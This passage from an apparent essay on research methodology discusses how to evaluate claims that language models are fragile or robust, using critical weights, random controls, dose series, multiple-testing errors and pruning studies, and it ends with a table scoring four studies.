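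It is fair to object that a heart is a large part of a person, while the critical weight in Llama-7B is one number in seven billion. If only 20% of dependable systems could fail from so small a change, the ratio could be as high as 5. But deleting one character from a long program can stop it from running, and many programs are dependable. Nobody seems to have measured, in a fair sample, what share of dependable systems could fail this way, so anyone who infers fragility from the collapse is guessing at that share, usually without saying so.

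A test is useful if fragile and dependable systems would perform differently on it. Suppose 80% of fragile systems fail at least once in 1,000 changes drawn from ordinary use, and only 5% of dependable ones do. A failure then multiplies the odds that a system is fragile by 16, which would raise a 50% probability of fragility to 94%.

### The worst of a billion changes

People usually find critical weights by searching for them, and the worst result of a long search can be far worse than a typical one. Suppose a random change does more than x units of damage with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The average damage is 2 units. The worst of a billion such changes typically does about 32,000 units, because 1/32,000² is about one in a billion. Someone who heard only about the worst change could overestimate the average by a factor of 16,000.

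The gap between the worst damage and the average is sometimes smaller. If damage followed a bell curve, the worst of a billion changes would be only about six standard deviations above the average. Researchers have to sample ordinary changes as well to find out how large the gap is.

The worst case matters if someone is trying to break the model. An attacker who can alter the weights needs to find only one whose alteration breaks it, and the search takes little compute, since Yu and colleagues found their candidates with a single prompt. So the collapse of Llama-7B is good evidence that the model is vulnerable to such an attacker, but poor evidence about accidental changes.

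A search for the most damaging change also picks out measurements that look bad by chance, as does taking the worst of several paraphrases. If 1,000 changes are all harmless and each measurement has a random error of one point, the worst change will seem to lower the score by about three points. Measuring that change again on new text would remove most of the apparent drop. Selection may also partly explain why emergent misalignment looked more common on the eight selected questions than on the preregistered ones.

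Random error can't explain a 214-fold rise in perplexity, but it can produce false candidates for critical weights. Wesel found that some activation spikes appeared only with the demonstration prompt from the original study and vanished when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every passage. The published list includes only two critical weights for that model. A consistent spike is therefore a good reason to test a weight, but it doesn't by itself show that the weight is critical.

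In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen distinguishes exploratory research, which looks for regularities, from confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made beforehand. Nguyen notes that most successes in AI come from exploratory research. Exploration is a legitimate way to find a critical weight, but a claim about other models needs confirmatory research.

### Dead salmon

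In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests produce about 500 positive results even when there is no effect to find.

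*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem and some harder ones. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use the activations of the language model BERT to tell whether a film review was positive. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but not reliably better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This is because random layers preserve much of the information about the words.

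Some results pass this control. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. They also predicted where a place is on the map much better from the last layers of a small Pythia model than from versions with randomised layers.

The test itself is simple. If B random networks go through the same analysis as the real one,

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

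With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

A random network is a poor control for a claim of fragility because it has no writing ability for a change to destroy. A better control is a set of random changes to the same trained model. Suppose removing a critical weight does more damage than removing any of 100 random weights, which gives a p-value of 0.01. This is good evidence that the weight is unusually important, but not that the model is fragile. If the 100 random removals were harmless, they are slight evidence against fragility. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the error of treating such a result as evidence of fragility, which is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity the claim is about.

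### Nine requirements

A study that supports a claim of fragility should have:

- a stated class of changes and a measure of their size
- random controls of matching size
- a graded series of doses
- changes that keep the model near normal operation
- more than one measure of failure
- models chosen without regard to the result
- an identified mechanism
- an attempt at repair
- an estimate of how often the change occurs in use

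A study can be valuable without most of these, but they become necessary as its claim broadens from one change in one model to a whole class of systems.

A claim of fragility must first specify the class of changes, because no system is fragile or robust to everything. A claim about random faults, for example, is different from one about rounding or attacks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly requires researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer and how much weight each question gets.

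Controls show how much of the damage depends on which part of the model is changed. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) removed 3% of the weights in each matrix of Llama-2-7B, choosing them in three ways. It judged the weights' importance based on further training on six languages.

| Weights removed | Perplexity, English | Perplexity, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.65 | 8.65 |
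| 3% most important | 15,738 | 369,028 |
| 3% at random | 8.36 | 9.84 |
| 3% least important | 7.65 | 8.56 |

Without the third row, a reader might conclude that removing 3% of this model's weights ruins it. The control matches the number of weights but not their values, so part of the difference could be because the important weights are larger.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such comparisons into a formal test. They removed each of four published circuits from small models and compared the damage with that from removing 100 random circuits. A circuit passed if removing it did more damage than removing at least 96 of the 100, which is enough to show at the 5% significance level that its removal does more damage than that of 90% of random circuits. All four passed when the random circuits were the same size and came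 from the rest of the model, and three passed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

However, for two of the tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed values with values from a similar prompt, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by. If removing more of a model can do less damage, then damage from removal is not enough to judge the whole model by either.

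### Doses and normal operation

Testing only one amount of damage can't show whether a model fails suddenly or gradually. *PIP* (2025) reports that OPT-6.7B, an older open model, worsened gradually. Its perplexity rose from 13.2 to 15.6 with 12.5% of the model removed, to 19.8 with 21.9% removed, and to 35.3 with 31.2% removed. The last figure alone wouldn't show whether the model could lose 10% without much harm.

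*SLORR* (2026) gives a longer series for a very small Llama model with 135 million parameters. The researchers compressed its weight matrices by replacing them with simpler approximations. They did the same to a copy trained with a penalty designed to make its matrices easier to compress.

| Share of parameters kept | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0 | 20.8 |
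| 80% | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| 60% | 746 | 31.8 |
| 50% | 6,205 | 101 |
| 40% | 48,167 | 2,114 |

An experiment that kept 40% would have shown both models collapsing. One that kept 60% would have shown that ordinary training produces a brittle model and that training with the penalty produces a fairly sturdy one. The series shows that both models have a breaking point, and that training can move it with a small increase in perplexity.

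Changes should also keep the model near normal operation, because abnormal values can themselves cause failures. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined this problem in causal tracing, the method behind ROME. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject of a prompt. They compared this with swapping in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-2 XL, the middle layers that supposedly store facts stood out two to five times as much with noise as with a swap.

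To find the reason, Zhang and Nanda examined the attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the end of a sentence. These heads normally give the right name 58% of their attention. After a swap, the heads behaved the same way but attended to the other name. After noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other, so the noise had disturbed how the heads work as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper result.

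This requirement has one exception. If the abnormal change happens in actual use, such as when a faulty editing tool rewrites a layer, testing it is realistic no matter how strange the activations become.

### Measures and models

Every measure of failure misses some effects. Zhang and Nanda give an example in which a swapped prompt had already lowered the probability of the right name to 3%. An attention head that suppresses the right name could lower that probability by at most three more percentage points, and measuring probability missed one such head. They found it by measuring the difference between the two names' logits, which has no lower limit.

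Measures of fragility have similar limits, which is why perplexity and accuracy gave such different results for OLMo-7B. At least one measure should test a task people use the model for, such as writing an answer.

The choice of models matters just as much. All five models that collapsed in the replication by Subramanian and colleagues came from work by Yu and colleagues, who had already located critical weights in them. The five-out-of-five result therefore shows that the original finding holds up, but it provides almost no evidence about how common critical weights are. The distinction Nguyen describes between reproducing a result and reproducing the wider conclusion someone drew from it applies here.

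A random sample would support a stronger claim. If ten models drawn at random all had a critical weight, one could be 95% confident that at least 74% of the models in the sampled group have one, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. This still wouldn't show that all large models have one, and it would provide no evidence about designs outside that group.

The answer also depends on whether one part means a single weight or a whole expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a few critical experts are common in open mixture-of-experts models, whereas Wesel found critical single weights in only one of four. Both can be right, because removing a whole expert is a much larger change.

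### Mechanism, repair and frequency

A failure rate is useful even without an explanation, but it applies only to models and changes like those tested. Extending it to others requires knowing the mechanism behind the failures. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a "phone" label on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which made it easy to predict the effect of other labels.

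Kästner and Crook argue that locating a part is only one step towards understanding a whole system. Researchers also have to work out what the part does and manipulate it systematically, as biologists do with organisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that an explanation should be open to disproof and should match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. The massive-activation account of critical weights meets this standard fairly well because it makes a risky prediction, still untested, that models without massive activations should be harder to ruin.

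Trying to repair a weakness can show whether it belongs to one finished model or to all models of its kind. If an easy repair works, as the correction to ROME's code did, it rules out the strongest claim, that models of this kind are fundamentally fragile. A failed repair is weaker evidence, because a better one may exist.

The repair also needs testing for side effects. *PatchBench* (2026) does this for methods that correct a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. It takes 50 prompts on which a given model failed, then checks the corrected model on similar prompts and on general knowledge. Because the 50 prompts are known failures, they can't show how often the model failed before correction.

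Of the things a claim of fragility must show, studies of brittleness most often leave out how frequently the harmful change occurs. Suppose one change does 100 units of harm and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any day, while another does one unit and has a one-in-ten chance. The average daily harm is 0.0001 units from the first and 0.1 from the second. Researchers would probably write a paper about the first, even though the second does 1,000 times as much harm on average.

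### Claims of robustness

The same demands apply to claims that models are robust. Even a very unreliable car can run without its back seats. If 90% of fragile systems contain a part they can lose, finding such a part multiplies the odds that a system is robust by at most 1.11. In many pruning studies, researchers remove the layers that seem to matter least, so they are also searching, but for the mildest result.

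*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) predicts that performance falls little when 30–50% of a model is removed. But the researchers retrained the reduced models as text encoders, which turn text into vectors for search or comparison and don't generate text, and they inferred performance from the training loss. The result supports robustness for encoding after retraining, and the evidence on layer removal suggests that text generation would suffer more.

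Studies can also exclude their worst cases. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) left out two models and one pruning method after the first tests because the damage was too great. One of the two models was Falcon-7B, whose perplexity rose from 19.9 to 85.7 under a method that most models tolerated. This was sensible for a study of summaries, because a badly damaged model doesn't write summaries worth checking. But citing the remaining models as evidence of robustness ignores the cases that were excluded because the damage was too great.

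### Four studies scored

The table scores three studies of brittleness and one of robustness on how well they support a general claim about fragility or robustness. Not all of the researchers set out to make such a claim, so a "no" is not necessarily a fault. "Normal range" also includes changes that engineers make in practice. Only the work on ROME edits includes a failure rate, which was low.

| Study | Changes defined | Controls | Doses | Normal range | Several measures | Choice of models | Mechanism | Repair | Frequency |
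|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, one weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Wesel, weights in experts | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues, ROME edits | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gromov and colleagues, layer removal | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
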